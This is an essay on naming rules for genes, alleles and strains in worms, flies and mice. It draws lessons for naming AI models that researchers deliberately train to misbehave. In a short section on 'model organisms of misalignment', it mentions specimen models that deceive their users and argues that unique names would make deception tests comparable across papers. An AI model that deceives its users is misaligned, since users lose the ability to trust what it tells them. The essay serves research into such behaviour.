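# Naming rules for genes, alleles and strains, and what a naming scheme for misaligned AI models would need

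## Genes, alleles and strains, and why their names need rules

Genetic nomenclature is the set of rules biologists use to name genes, their variant forms (alleles), and the lines of laboratory animals that carry them (strains). Laboratories breed mutant animals and send them to one another, so a mouse strain from one university appears in papers from many others, and readers need to know which strain was used. Dunn, Gruneberg and Snell published the first rules for mice in 1940. The current version, the International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice's *Guidelines for Nomenclature of Genes, Genetic Markers, Alleles, and Mutations* (2024), also covers rats.

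Similarly, AI safety researchers have begun to keep and exchange AI models deliberately trained to misbehave so that others can study the fault. Geneticists' rules are one possible pattern for naming these models. How much would carry over depends on what each rule does in animal genetics and how well it works there.

Many of the naming rules were developed for three species. The mouse is the standard laboratory mammal in genetics, and its gene names follow the human ones where possible. Geneticists have studied the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* for more than a century, and they named many of its genes after the appearance of mutant flies. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, or *C. elegans*, is a transparent roundworm one millimetre long that Sydney Brenner began using in the 1960s to study development and the nervous system. Over a thousand laboratories work on it, according to *A Transparent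 Window into Biology* (Corsi, Wightman and Chalfie, 2015).

### A worm that crawls badly

One of Brenner's worms is small and moves in slow, jerky loops because of a fault in a gene with the symbol *unc-10*. "Unc" is short for "uncoordinated", and the number means this was the tenth gene to receive an *unc* name.

The mouse committee defines a gene as a functional unit, usually one that encodes a protein or an RNA molecule, whose inheritance an experimenter can follow. The gene *unc-10* encodes a protein called Rim, which sits where nerve cells release their chemical signals. Koushika, Richmond and colleagues (2001), in *A post-docking role for active zone protein Rim*, recorded from the junctions between nerve and muscle in worms that lack Rim. The muscle's response to a stimulated nerve was only a third of its normal size, which is a plausible cause of the bad crawling.

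An allele is one version of a gene. The wild type is the normal version, or the normal animal, that researchers compare others against. Worm geneticists write the wild-type allele as a plus sign. A mutation is a change that produces a variant allele, usually with a visible effect. But the International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice counts a deliberately disabled mouse gene as a mutant allele even if the mouse looks healthy.

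Worm researchers have isolated many mutant alleles of *unc-10*. The allele *e102* leaves the gene with part of its function, while *md1117* removes its whole coding region. Koushika and colleagues put a shortened version of the Rim gene into worms with each allele, and it restored function in the *e102* worms but not in the *md1117* worms. Someone who read only that "an *unc-10* mutant" had recovered would not know that the result depended on the allele. So worm geneticists write the allele in brackets after the gene, as in *unc-10(e102)*.

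An animal's genotype is its genetic composition, usually given as particular alleles of particular genes. Its phenotype is its observable traits, which result from both its genotype and its environment. The phenotype of *unc-10* mutants includes abnormal crawling, feeding, defecation and mating, as well as tolerance of aldicarb, a poison that blocks the breakdown of a chemical signal between nerve and muscle.

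Most animals carry two copies of most genes. An animal with two identical alleles of a gene is homozygous for it, and one with two different alleles is heterozygous. A recessive phenotype appears only when both copies carry the variant, whereas a dominant phenotype needs only one. If the bad crawl of an *unc-10* mutant is recessive, a worm with one wild-type and one mutant copy would crawl normally. Most *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites, which fertilise their own eggs. If this worm did so, about a quarter of its offspring would inherit two mutant copies and crawl badly, half would inherit one, and a quarter none.

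The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice reserves the words "dominant" and "recessive" for phenotypes, though geneticists often apply them loosely to genes and alleles. The committee does so because the same mutation can be dominant for one phenotype and recessive for another. In its example, a mouse with one copy of the patch mutation (*Ph*) has altered pigmentation, which is a dominant effect, and a mouse with two copies dies, which is a recessive effect.

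A strain is a maintained line of animals with a defined ancestry or genetic make-up. The allele *e102* is available in a worm strain called CB102, where CB stands for the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology, where Brenner worked. Careful records list gene, allele and strain separately. OpenWorm's *CB102 unc-10(e102)X* (2017), a filmed observation of one such worm, has a field for each and another for the chromosome (X). The separation is useful because a strain can carry several mutations at once. Corsi and colleagues describe the strain name as a shorthand for animals with complicated genotypes.

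A stock is the actual supply of animals that a laboratory or stock centre draws from. Worm stocks survive freezing for years and revive when thawed, so a central collection can practically hold a great many of them. Before ordering *CB933*, another uncoordinated worm, from the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, a customer can read its genotype, *unc-17(e245)*; a description, "severe coiler at all stages"; the chemical that caused the mutation; and the maker, S. Brenner.

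Mouse geneticists rely on inbred strains. Breeders mate brother with sister for many generations until the animals are almost genetically identical. If a mutant then differs from its unmutated relatives, the mutation is the most likely reason. The reference DNA sequence for the mouse comes from one inbred strain, C57BL/6J. Worm lines become similarly uniform with less work from the breeder, because a self-fertilising line loses its heterozygotes without arranged matings.

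### Four names for one gene, one name for two

The gene *unc-10* is also called *rim-1*, T10A3.1 and CELE_T10A3.1. ACGT's *What's in a (gene) name?*, by a former project manager at WormBase, the worm researchers' shared database until its last release in July 2025, explains how one gene gets so many names. For about two decades, worm geneticists found genes by finding mutants and named the genes after them; *unc-10* dates from that period. Then the genome project began, and software predicted genes directly from the DNA sequence, one cloned stretch at a time. The first gene predicted on the stretch called T10A3 became T10A3.1. CELE_T10A3.1 is the same label with a species prefix. The symbol *rim-1* refers to the protein, which other researchers had already found in vertebrates.

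For a while nobody knew that these labels belonged together. An undated abstract on WormBase, *UNC 10*, describes how one group found out. Crosses had shown roughly where the mutants' gene lay on the X chromosome. The group, which was interested in the worm's version of Rim for other reasons, noticed that the Rim gene lay in the same region. They put a piece of DNA containing the Rim gene into *unc-10* mutants, and the worms' behaviour recovered. They then examined the DNA of ten *unc-10* alleles and found that one, *md1117*, was a deletion of about 8,600 DNA letters that removed the Rim gene's entire coding region. Koushika and colleagues later reported damage to the Rim gene in nine independently isolated *unc-10* mutants, which makes it almost certain that *unc-10* is the Rim gene.

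Carelessness is one source of extra names, and ACGT mentions worm researchers who named a gene without first checking the literature. But *unc-10* and T10A3.1 each came from a sensible procedure, and it took laboratory work to show that they were one gene, so no rule applied at the time of naming could have prevented the duplicate. A good system also needs a way to merge names later and keep the discarded ones searchable, because old papers still contain them. Neighbouring databases add more names. Protein Ontology's record for the protein, *Rab-3-interacting molecule unc-10 (worm)*, lists "RIMS1 (worm)" and "uncoordinated protein 10 (worm)" among its synonyms.

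The symbol *twk-18* had the opposite problem, because two groups of worm researchers used it for two different genes. WormBase staff explained in a database remark that the officially approved *twk-18* was the gene C24A3.6, and that the unapproved use became an "other-name" for *unc-58*, whose sequence label is T06H11.1.

A reader would find it hard to tell the two genes apart from context. Their entries at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, NCBI's *twk-18 TWiK family of potassium channels protein 18* and NCBI's *unc-58 Potassium channel domain-containing protein;Uncoordinated protein 58*, both describe a channel that lets potassium out of cells. A sentence in an old paper about "the potassium channel gene *twk-18*" would fit either gene. The approved *twk-18* also has other names. BioGRID's *TWK-18*, an entry in a database of protein interactions, lists *twk-2*, *mah-2*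 and *unc-110* as alternatives.

The two basic failures of naming are giving one thing many names and giving many things the same name. The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice cites preventing both as the reason for keeping a central repository of mouse gene names. When a gene has many names, a search for one of them misses the papers that use the others. When two genes share a name, a search returns results about both, and the reader may combine them into an account of a gene that does not exist. The second error is probably harder to notice, because nothing appears to be missing. A list of synonyms fixes the first failure fairly well but helps much less with the second. Listing the worm gene name *twk-18* under two genes warns the reader, but someone still has to open each old paper and work out which gene it is about.

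### What a name is for

The mouse committee states that the primary purpose of a gene's name and symbol is to identify the gene uniquely, so that information in papers and databases can be matched to the correct gene.

Many names also describe what they name, so a worm geneticist who reads *unc-10* knows what to look for on the dish. Some give credit, or at least record an origin. The first targeted mutation of the mouse gene *Cftr* from the University of North Carolina is written *Cftr* with tm1Unc as a superscript, or *Cftr*[tm1Unc] in plain text, and Unc is the university's registered code. Names can also show relationships. The mouse genes *Glra1*, *Glra2* and *Glra3* share a stem because they belong to one family, and a mouse gene with a recognisable human counterpart should, where possible, take the human gene's name.

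These jobs conflict. A descriptive name can turn out to be wrong, and the International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice gives the example of a "liver-specific protein" that later studies find in other organs. Geneticists must then either keep a misleading name or add a new one, which leaves the gene with two. The sequence labels of the worm have a milder version of the same defect. Their numbers originally followed the order of the genes along the DNA, but a gene discovered late takes the next free number, so F46H5.12 could end up between F46H5.3 and F46H5.4.

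The mouse committee considered naming alleles with small engineered changes by the exact change, such as the replacement of one DNA letter with another, but rejected the idea. Two laboratories could make the same change independently, and their alleles might still differ elsewhere in the gene. The same name would then refer to two different alleles.

A description may also fit some alleles of a gene but not others. This gene's synonym, *unc-110*, comes from the uncoordinated movement of worms with the original mutations, which make the channel more active. Worms that lose the gene's function show no abnormality, according to BioGRID, so most ways of breaking the gene would not make a worm uncoordinated.

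Gene names also involve a trade-off between describing a mutant and showing which genes are related. InteractiveFly lists the fruit fly's version of the Rim gene as *Rab3 interacting molecule*, symbol *Rim*, after the protein. A biologist who knows the vertebrate protein will recognise the fly gene from its name, but not the worm gene *unc-10*. However, *Rim* doesn't indicate what happens to an animal without the gene. The stem *unc* describes the mutant and doesn't imply that genes are related. For example, *unc-10* encodes a protein of the nerve terminal and *unc-58* a potassium channel, but they share the stem because mutants of both crawled badly.

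Credit causes less trouble when it has a fixed place in the name. In *Cftr*[tm1Unc] it even helps with identification, because each laboratory numbers its own mutations and adds its own code, so two laboratories cannot produce the same name. Problems arise when discoverers keep the names they chose, because a gene that two groups publish independently can then end up with two names.

The mouse committee resolves most of these conflicts by putting a name's main purpose ahead of its secondary ones. It accepts that the name of a mutant trait may leave out much of what the mutation does, and asks for a name that is "succinct, memorable and, most importantly, unique". Details of how someone built an allele belong in publications and databases. Databases go further by giving each gene a permanent identifier that describes nothing, such as WBGene00006750 for *unc-10*.

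### Trained models as specimens

Researchers who exchange misbehaving AI models face the same two failures. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can run the model. A base model is the one a researcher starts from, and fine-tuning is further training of it, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training, so one training run can produce many checkpoints, which may behave differently. An AI specimen is a trained model that researchers keep for study because it shows a known misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Many researchers call it a "model organism of misalignment", after the biologists' term for species like the mouse and the worm. Specimens are easy to copy, and each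 group that receives one can rename the file, so the same weights may appear under different names in a paper, a download folder and somebody else's results. Different weights can just as easily end up with the same name. Two groups may train different base models to show the same behaviour and give both the same descriptive name, or one group may replace a checkpoint with a later one without changing the name. If a test for deception then works in one paper and fails in the next, readers cannot tell whether the test is unreliable or the two papers used different models.

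## How a gene gets its name in worms, flies and mice

Worm, fly and mouse geneticists all require each gene in a species to have a unique official name. They differ on who picks the name and what happens to it when researchers learn more about the gene. Worm researchers apply for the next number in a registered series. Fly researchers mostly accept the name in the first published paper. Mouse researchers copy the name of the matching human gene if there is one.

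### Worms: a class and a number

A worm gene's name consists of a gene class (a short general name that many genes share) and a number. Horvitz, Brenner and colleagues published the system in *A Uniform Genetic Nomenclature for the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1979), after representatives of all 23 laboratories then working on worm genetics had agreed to it. A class name had three lower-case letters, preferably pronounceable, and usually referred to the fault that researchers had first noticed or could most easily score.

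Each class had one laboratory that issued its numbers. The Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, for example, issued the *unc* numbers. A researcher elsewhere who found a new uncoordinated worm first had to show that the mutation lay in a new gene. The usual test is to cross the new mutant with mutants of known genes that have similar effects and lie at similar positions on the chromosome. If two recessive mutations are in different genes, the offspring inherit a working copy of each gene and crawl normally. If both are in the same gene, the offspring have no working copy and crawl badly. After ruling out the known genes, the researcher could write to Cambridge for a number. The researcher could also propose a new class, but Horvitz and colleagues preferred existing classes where practical.

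One laboratory issues the numbers, so two others cannot both give the name *unc-30* to different genes. The crossing test helps prevent one gene from getting two names, but it is less reliable because alleles of one gene do not always behave as the test predicts. *unc-60* and *unc-66* turned out to be the same gene, which kept the lower number. When the two names came from different classes, Horvitz and colleagues preferred the name with more alleles recorded under it, then the one from the more common class, then the one describing the more easily scored phenotype, and finally the one published first.

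Horvitz and colleagues also kept class names broad. Genes that affect a worm's response to the drug levamisole belong to the class *lev*. One mutant allele of such a gene may make a worm resistant and another may make it hypersensitive, so a class named "levamisole-resistant" would suit only some alleles. For similar reasons, they didn't use capital letters to mark dominance.

WormBase's *Revised Nomenclature* keeps most of this system. The Loer lab's *C. elegans Genetic Nomenclature Basics* explains that class names now have three or four letters because researchers needed more names. There were 31 classes in 1979, and there are now about 2,500. Many are named for what a gene makes instead of what its mutants look like. For example, *mlc-3* encodes a myosin light chain, a component of muscle. Researchers who want a gene number still consult the laboratory responsible for the class, and WormBase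 can approve a new class in confidence before publication. WormBase advises against names based only on RNAi, a method of lowering a gene's activity without altering its DNA, or on large automated surveys. It gives no reason, but such evidence is quick to collect, and a name based on it would be hard to withdraw.

Every *C. elegans* gene also has a sequence name, such as T10A3.1 for *unc-10*. If one gene can produce several versions of its protein, letters distinguish them, as in AC3.3a and AC3.3b. A sequence name requires no knowledge of what the gene does. Researchers may use it in print, and for many genes it is the only name available. *WormBase 2024* (Sternberg, Van Auken and colleagues, 2024) reports that 10,838 of the worm's 19,984 protein-coding genes had a name like *unc-10*. Researchers add about 180 such names a year, and at that pace naming the rest would take another fifty years.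 The most common problem with requests for new names is that the requested name already belongs to an unrelated gene, in the worm or in another laboratory species.

For other species of roundworm, researchers reuse the *C. elegans* name and put three letters in front of it. The counterparts of *tra-1* are *Cbr-tra-1* in *Caenorhabditis briggsae* and *Ppa-tra-1* in *Pristionchus pacificus*, according to WormBase's *Genetic Nomenclature for Nematodes*. If one *C. elegans* gene has two counterparts, researchers tell them apart with decimals, as in *Cbr-thoc-3.1* and *Cbr-thoc-3.2*. When researchers have an uncoordinated *C. briggsae* mutant but don't know which gene is mutated, they use a temporary name such as *Cbr-unc(s1270)*, where s1270 is the mutation. Once they find the gene, they give it the *unc* number of its *C. elegans* counterpart, or a new number if it has none.

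### Flies: the first author chooses

In 1910 Thomas Hunt Morgan found a fruit fly with white eyes and named the gene responsible *white* (Moorhouse 2005, *The Evolution of Gene Nomenclature*). Fruit flies normally have red eyes, so the name describes what happens when the gene is broken. Fly geneticists still let a gene's discoverer choose its name.

FlyBase's *Nomenclature*, the rulebook of the shared fruit-fly database, makes the habit a rule of precedence. The official name is normally the one used in the earliest peer-reviewed paper to report original research on the gene, and no other kind of publication counts. FlyBase therefore gives the date of publication top priority, whereas Horvitz and colleagues put it last. FlyBase makes an exception when the research community clearly favours another name, either for a single gene or to make the names in a gene family consistent. Curators need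 a good deal of judgement to apply this exception, because a clear preference is harder to check than a date.

Curators may also change an author's choice if it breaks one of the conditions for a valid name. The name must be unique among official fly names and relevant, meaning that it alludes to the gene's function, mutant phenotype or some other characteristic. It must also be inoffensive, a term FlyBase does not define, and it may not include the gene's sequence coordinates.

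A fly gene's symbol starts with a lowercase letter if researchers first named the gene for a recessive mutant, and with a capital if they first named it for a dominant one. The letter stays the same if someone later finds a different kind of allele. For example, *ci* is lowercase although it has a dominant allele, *ci*[D], and *Hn* has a capital although it has a recessive allele, *Hn*[r]. FlyBase also uses capitals for genes first named after the normal function of their product or after a related gene, so a reader can't tell from the capital in *Rim* whether anyone ever found a dominant mutant.

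Software predicts many fly genes before anyone studies them. Their placeholder symbols are CG and a number if the gene encodes a protein, or CR and a number if it does not. FlyBase leaves their full names blank. Some general labels for mutants, such as *fs* for "female sterile", are also placeholders. A more meaningful published name normally replaces a placeholder, but a mutant label stays if the first paper to characterise the gene reuses it, or if fly researchers clearly prefer it.

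Letting authors choose names makes related genes harder to find. Worm and human geneticists can often find them by searching for a shared prefix, but Attrill, Falls and colleagues (2015) point out in *FlyBase* that this generally fails in flies, because authors named the genes one at a time and often after a particular mutant. FlyBase curators have had to compile lists of related genes by hand from the literature. By September 2015 they had 278 groups, covering about 15 per cent of the fly's protein-coding genes.

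### Mice: the human name first

The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice copies a human gene's name and symbol where it can. The human gene *APOE* is *Apoe* in the mouse, since mouse symbols normally have one capital followed by small letters. The committee does not allow an added M for "mouse". FlyBase leaves out a D for *Drosophila*, and WormBase discourages a *w* for "worm".

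The committee prefers that researchers consult a gene family's curator before adding a member. The family's shared stem can be followed by letters as well as numbers. For example, the carboxylesterase 2 family runs from *Ces2a* to *Ces2h*.

Gene symbols can clash when naming isn't coordinated between species, as happened with two yeasts. In both, geneticists used *cdc*, for "cell division cycle", for genes whose mutants failed to divide properly, and each community numbered its genes separately. The gene for the main enzyme that drives division is *cdc2* in fission yeast and *CDC28* in budding yeast. Fission yeast also has a *cdc28* and budding yeast a *CDC2*, but neither is the gene for this enzyme. According to *Revised fission yeast gene and allele nomenclature guidelines for machine readability*, the symbols will stay as they are because so many papers use them. Under the Rat Genome Database's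 *Quick Guide to Gene Nomenclature*, a symbol should not match that of an unrelated gene in another species.

Because mouse gene names follow human ones, they depend on decisions about human genes. The 2017 edition of *Genenames.org*, a report from the committee that names human genes, describes more than 4,000 edits to human gene names in 2015. The committee wanted to make the names simpler and more standard before transferring them to other species. It didn't change the gene symbols, so most people who use the symbols wouldn't have noticed the edits.

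Worm researchers have moved in the same direction. Sternberg and colleagues report a preference for the human gene's name when a worm gene has a well-characterised human counterpart. But a shared name implies that the two genes descend from one ancestral gene, and WormBase has had to rename some genes after this proved wrong.

### When the gene behind a mutant turns up

Mouse geneticists know some genes only because they noticed an unusual mutant. They name such a gene after its first mutant, as in *rs* for recessive spotting, *cir* for circling and *Aft* for abnormal feet and tail. A lowercase first letter marks a recessive phenotype. If a later mutant looks different but has a mutation in the same gene, its symbol becomes a superscript on the first mutant's symbol. Grey coat turned out to be an allele of recessive spotting, so its symbol is *rs*[grc].

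When someone identifies the gene behind a mutant, the gene takes its name from its protein or its human counterpart, and the old mutant symbol becomes a superscript that names the allele. For example, W was the symbol for a mutant called dominant spotting, and v marked a viable version of it. The gene turned out to be *Kit*, so this allele is now written *Kit*[W-v], with a hyphen joining the two old symbols. The W stays capitalized because a mutant symbol keeps the original case of its first letter.

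The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice recommends giving a gene a different name from its mutant, even if the gene is new to science and has no other name. Otherwise the same word would refer to both the mutant and the normal gene, and to both a visible trait and a piece of DNA. The human committee has gone further and stopped naming phenotypes, and it doesn't name alleles either, according to the 2021 edition of *Genenames.org*.

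Worm geneticists generally keep the mutant's name for the gene. They kept the name *unc-10* after discovering that the gene encodes Rim, and allele names such as *e102* are not descriptive. The gene *twk-18* has a synonym, *unc-110*, that fits only some of its mutants. Under the mouse rule, *unc-110* would have become the name of an allele, and it would have been accurate.

| | Worm | Fly | Mouse |
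|---|---|---|---|
| Usual source of the name | Researcher's request for a number in a class | First peer-reviewed research paper | Human counterpart, if there is one |
| Examples | *unc-10*, *mlc-3* | *white*, *Rim* | *Kit*, *Apoe* |
| Label before a fuller name | Sequence name, such as T10A3.1 | CG or CR number | Mutant's name, if a mutant revealed the gene |
| First letter of the symbol | Always small | Small if first named for a recessive mutant, otherwise normally a capital | Capital, except for recessive mutants |
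| After the gene behind a mutant turns up | Gene normally keeps its name | Gene keeps its name unless it was a placeholder | Gene gets a new name and the old one moves to the allele |

### The case for descriptive names

Descriptive names are easier to remember than permanent identifiers such as WBGene00006750. WormBase acknowledges that its identifiers are not very readable and are easy to miscopy.

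Researchers have to choose the description early, when they know least about the gene. In the mouse committee's example, whoever names a "liver-specific protein" has found it in the liver but may not have looked everywhere else. The *Quick Guide to Nomenclature for Genes* from the mouse genome database (MGD) avoids this problem by keeping tissue specificity out of gene symbols.

The mouse rules contain other precautions of this kind. Some stretches of DNA that influence a measurable trait have disease names. The committee keeps those names, but new names must refer to the trait researchers measured. Regions that control gene activity get only the letters *Rr* and a number. One region can influence several genes, some of them far away, so naming it after the first gene researchers linked to it would mislead.

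So descriptions of what somebody saw or measured are safer than conclusions about what a gene is for. *Kit*[W-v], which keeps the mutant's name as the name of the allele, will remain a fair description of spotted mice whatever biologists learn about *Kit*. The gene's full name in the mouse guidelines, "Kit oncogene", is a less safe description. An oncogene is a gene that can contribute to cancer when it is altered or overactive, so a reader would not expect a spotted coat from the name.

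Even an accurate descriptive name can stop being useful. The worm gene *daf-21* got its class name, *daf*, from abnormal formation of the dauer, a dormant larva. Several researchers asked for a new name, and the gene is now called *hsp-90*, after the heat-shock protein it encodes. Biologists know that protein from many other species.

Placeholder names let researchers refer to a gene without committing to a view of what it does, though the gene needs a second name later. Besides sequence names, worm geneticists have used *tag*, for "temporarily assigned gene name", for genes they had deliberately disrupted but knew little about.

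### Permitted characters

A name also has to be easy to type, print and search for. Horvitz and colleagues kept superscripts, subscripts and Greek letters out of worm names to make them easy to type and print. They also barred laboratories from ending their letter prefixes for mutations in *i*, *l* or *o*, which a reader might mistake for part of the number that follows.

Tuli, Daul and Schedl (2018), in *Caenorhabditis nomenclature*, add that worm gene names avoid ordinary words, and that their format makes papers well suited to text mining, the automatic extraction of facts from publications. Software can find *unc-10* in a paper fairly easily because little else in English looks like it, but a fly gene named *white* is much harder to find. Tuli and colleagues also repeat a remark by Jonathan Hodgkin, who oversaw worm names for two decades, that the hyphen stands for the worm because in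 print it is about a millimetre long, like the worm.

FlyBase bans ten characters from gene symbols: the slash, backslash, semicolon, asterisk, and opening and closing curly, angle and square brackets. Many of these already have a meaning in written genotypes, so a gene symbol that contained one would make the genotype ambiguous. A slash separates the alleles on the two copies of a chromosome, and a backslash follows the abbreviation for a species. Curly brackets enclose inserted DNA. Square brackets replace superscripts in plain text files. A superscript asterisk marks a mutant allele whose exact identity is unknown. FlyBase also bans spaces, and letters from any alphabet except English and Greek.

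The rodent rules are stricter. RGD permits only Roman letters and Arabic numerals, with hyphens in a few set cases, and both rodent databases limit a symbol to ten characters. MGD also allows hyphens in only a few cases, such as between two adjacent numbers in *Lamb1-2*, which would otherwise read as *Lamb12*.

In all three communities, names that differ only in capitalization can still be confused. In worms, *unc-10* is the gene, UNC-10 is its protein, and Unc is the phenotype, so a search that ignores capitals returns results for both the gene and the protein. In flies, *fs* and *Fs* are both prefixes for female-sterile genes, so two gene symbols may differ only in the capitalization of one letter.

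ACGT describes an early database of mapped worm genes in which some gene names contained asterisks. The database software also used the asterisk as a wildcard, a character that matches any text, so a search for `unc*` would find every name beginning with *unc*. An asterisk in a gene's name therefore looked like a wildcard, which caused "all manner of problems". ACGT advises against ever allowing asterisks or question marks in valid gene names. The standard worm format allows neither, so automatically checking each new entry against it would have caught them.

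Mouse geneticists still accept asterisks in allele names. The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice lists *Apoe*[tm1(APOE\*2)Mae] among its approved examples. In this allele, part of a human gene replaces the mouse version.

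## How allele names record who made a mutation and how

A gene name such as *mec-7* covers every version of the gene, so geneticists need separate names for particular mutations. A busy laboratory can isolate thousands of mutations, and an office that had to approve each name would soon fall behind. Worm and mouse geneticists instead register a code for each laboratory once and let the laboratory number its own mutations. Fly geneticists don't use laboratory codes, and a fly allele's name usually shows much less about where the allele came from.

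### Worms: a code for each laboratory and one series of numbers

Under the scheme that Horvitz and colleagues published in 1979, each worm laboratory registers a code in capitals for its strains and another in small letters for its mutations. The Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge has CB and *e* (for "england", according to the Loer lab), and Horvitz's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has MT and *n*. New laboratories still register codes. In two announcements in autumn 2015, WormBase (2015) welcomed 35 of them, including Daniel Williams's laboratory at Coastal Carolina University, which received CCU and *myr*.

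A mutation's name is the allele code followed by a number. Corsi and colleagues give the example *mec-7(e1506)*. The gene, *mec-7*, is the seventh in the class *mec*, for "mechanosensory abnormality". In the mutation's name, *e* is the Cambridge code and 1506 is the number in the Cambridge series. Each laboratory numbers all its mutations in a single series, whichever genes they are in, so *e1506* identifies the mutation even without *mec-7* in front.

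This suits worm geneticists because they have often found a mutant long before they found the gene. They can number a mutation on the day they isolate it. Until they know the gene, they can use the number alone or add a provisional class, as in *lin(e1413)*. Horvitz and colleagues state that "Mutations are never renamed", so if somebody later assigns the mutation to a different gene, only the word in front of the bracket changes. The alleles of *unc-66* kept their numbers when they became alleles of *unc-60*.

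A single series also lets worm geneticists leave out gene names. Horvitz and colleagues give one strain's genotype as *dpy-5(e61) him-1(e879) I; unc-17(e245) IV; nuc-1(e1392) X*, and then shorten it to *e61 e879; e245; e1392*. The shorter version is harder to read, but anyone with a list of alleles could recover the full one from it.

Authors may add a short suffix after an allele's name to describe a property of the mutation, such as *ts* for "temperature sensitive". The suffix isn't part of the name, so *e1324ts* and *e1324* refer to the same mutation. Horvitz and colleagues ask authors to define each suffix when they first use it, which is sensible because the meanings have changed. In 1979 *r* stood for "resistant", but Corsi and colleagues use it for "revertant", a mutation that undoes an earlier one.

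### Why no central office approves each allele

An allele name contains a letter code for the laboratory the mutation came from and a number that distinguishes it from that laboratory's other mutations. To keep names unique, the registry therefore only has to make sure that no two laboratories have the same code.

The system works well when a paper draws on many sources. *Nematode Autotomy Requires Molting and Entails Tissue Healing without Obvious Regeneration*, a study of worms that shed part of their bodies, lists mutants under at least twenty allele codes. Among them are *jkk-1(km2)* and *max-2(cy2)*, from two laboratories that could both use the number 2 without consulting each other because their codes differ. The list also includes *csp-1(n4967)*, whose high number suggests how many mutations one laboratory can name.

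The registry does not always enforce the ban on codes that end in *i*, *l* or *o*. One code from 2015 is *sml*, for Buck Samuel's laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine. A reader could mistake its mutation *sml12* for *sm112*, mutation 112 from a laboratory with the code *sm*.

In the 2015 lists, some strain codes differ from another laboratory's allele code only in capitalization. LTM is the strain code of Levi Morran's laboratory at Emory University, and *ltm* is the allele code of Lesley MacNeil's laboratory at McMaster University. YAN and *yan* also belong to different laboratories, one in Kunming and one in Shanghai. Horvitz and colleagues asked only that strain codes differ from allele codes, so these pairs follow their rule. A case-insensitive search will mix one laboratory's strains with another's mutations.

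A laboratory's allele code has one to three letters and cannot end in *i*, *l* or *o*, which allows 23 × (1 + 26 + 26²) = 16,169 codes. The 1979 scheme allowed at most two letters, which gives 23 × (1 + 26) = 621. WormBase at one point listed more than 500 registered laboratories, so two letters would not have lasted much longer. All 35 of the laboratories announced in 2015 received three-letter allele codes.

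According to *Caenorhabditis nomenclature*, the laboratory's head is responsible for checking the numbering. Nobody outside the laboratory checks the numbers as they are assigned, so if a student uses one twice, the mistake may go unnoticed until both mutations appear in the same database.

The codes also record origin less exactly than they appear to. According to WormBase, *e* first referred to the Cambridge laboratory and now refers to Jonathan Hodgkin's laboratory in Oxford, and *st* moved with Robert Waterston from St Louis to Seattle. A reader who looks up *e* today may write to Oxford about a mutation that Brenner's group made in Cambridge. Oxford is probably the right address, because Hodgkin was a member of the Cambridge laboratory in 1979, but for other codes a reader would need to know the code's history.

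### Double mutations and added genes

When a gene that already has one mutation acquires a second, worm geneticists write the two mutation names one after the other. The allele *egl-1(n1084n3082)* has mutations 1084 and 3082 from Horvitz's laboratory in the same copy of *egl-1*. It appears in the autotomy study and in *LIN-3/EGF Promotes the Programmed Cell Death of Specific Cells in Caenorhabditis elegans*. The names need no separator because the second *n* shows where the second name begins.

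Often the second mutation partly or wholly undoes the first. WormBase gives the example of *unc-17(e245e2608)*, in which *e2608* partly restores what *e245* damaged. Corsi and colleagues give *e1498u124r*, where *u* is another laboratory's code and the final *r* marks the revertant. One laboratory also has *r* as its allele code, as in *r293*, but digits always follow a laboratory code, so a reader can tell it from the suffix. A new number for the combined allele would have been shorter, but keeping both names shows that the gene was mutated twice and lets a reader look up each mutation.

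Worm geneticists use a similar scheme to name transgenes, which are pieces of DNA that researchers have put into an animal. In *muIs35*, *mu* is the code of the Kenyon laboratory, *Is* means that the DNA has integrated into a chromosome, and 35 is a serial number. In *evEx1*, from the Culotti laboratory, *Ex* means that the DNA sits outside the chromosomes, in a long array of copies. The transgene's contents can follow its name in square brackets, as in *juEx1[ept-1(+)]*, which carries a normal copy of the gene *ept-1*. In worm names, these brackets don't stand for superscripts.

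The name changes if the DNA moves. The LIN-3 study describes *tpIs8* as an integrated version of *tpEx270*, a connection readers could not infer from the two names alone.

Authors sometimes drop the code. *Keeping neurons in shape with fats*, a teaching guide to a paper on ageing nerve cells, notes that the paper shortens names like *juEx1[ept-1(+)]* to *Ex1[ept-1(+)]*. The short name works within one paper, but elsewhere *Ex1* could be the first array from any worm laboratory. The guide also shortens *ept-1(tm3093)* to *ept-1(0)*, where 0 stands for any allele that has lost its function. A student can follow the experiment from the short form but can't tell from it which worm to order.

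### Mice: the gene, the method, a number and the maker

Mouse geneticists use the same two parts, a registered code and a serial number, and add an abbreviation for the method. In *Cftr*[tm1Unc], *Cftr* is the gene involved in cystic fibrosis, *tm* stands for "targeted mutation", and *Unc* is the code for the University of North Carolina. Researchers make a targeted mutation by altering a chosen gene in embryonic stem cells and breeding mice from them. In *Fgf1*[em1Mcw], *em* stands for "endonuclease-mediated", and *1Mcw* marks the first such mutation of *Fgf1* from the Medical College of Wisconsin. An endonuclease is an enzyme that cuts DNA. In methods such as CRISPR, researchers direct it to a chosen site, and the cell's repair of the cut leaves a change.

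A plain *m* marks mutations that arose spontaneously or after treatment with chemicals or radiation, and *Gt* marks a gene trap, a piece of DNA that inserts at random and disrupts the gene it lands in. Well-known spontaneous mutants can keep their old symbols as superscripts, as in *Kit*[W-v].

A mouse laboratory starts a new count for each gene, so the superscript alone doesn't identify an allele. The university's first targeted mutation in any other gene would also be tm1Unc. This matters less than it would in worms, because anyone who makes a targeted mutation has to choose the gene beforehand. But if an author leaves out the gene, readers can't tell which mouse allele is meant, though they could still identify a worm allele.

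Mouse laboratory codes usually have three or four letters, starting with a capital. A laboratory uses the same code for its alleles and its strains. The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice lists codes for institutions, such as Mit for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and for individual researchers, such as Leh for Hans Lehrach. A personal code is probably safer, because if two groups share an institution's code and target the same gene, they have to agree on which of them made allele number 1.

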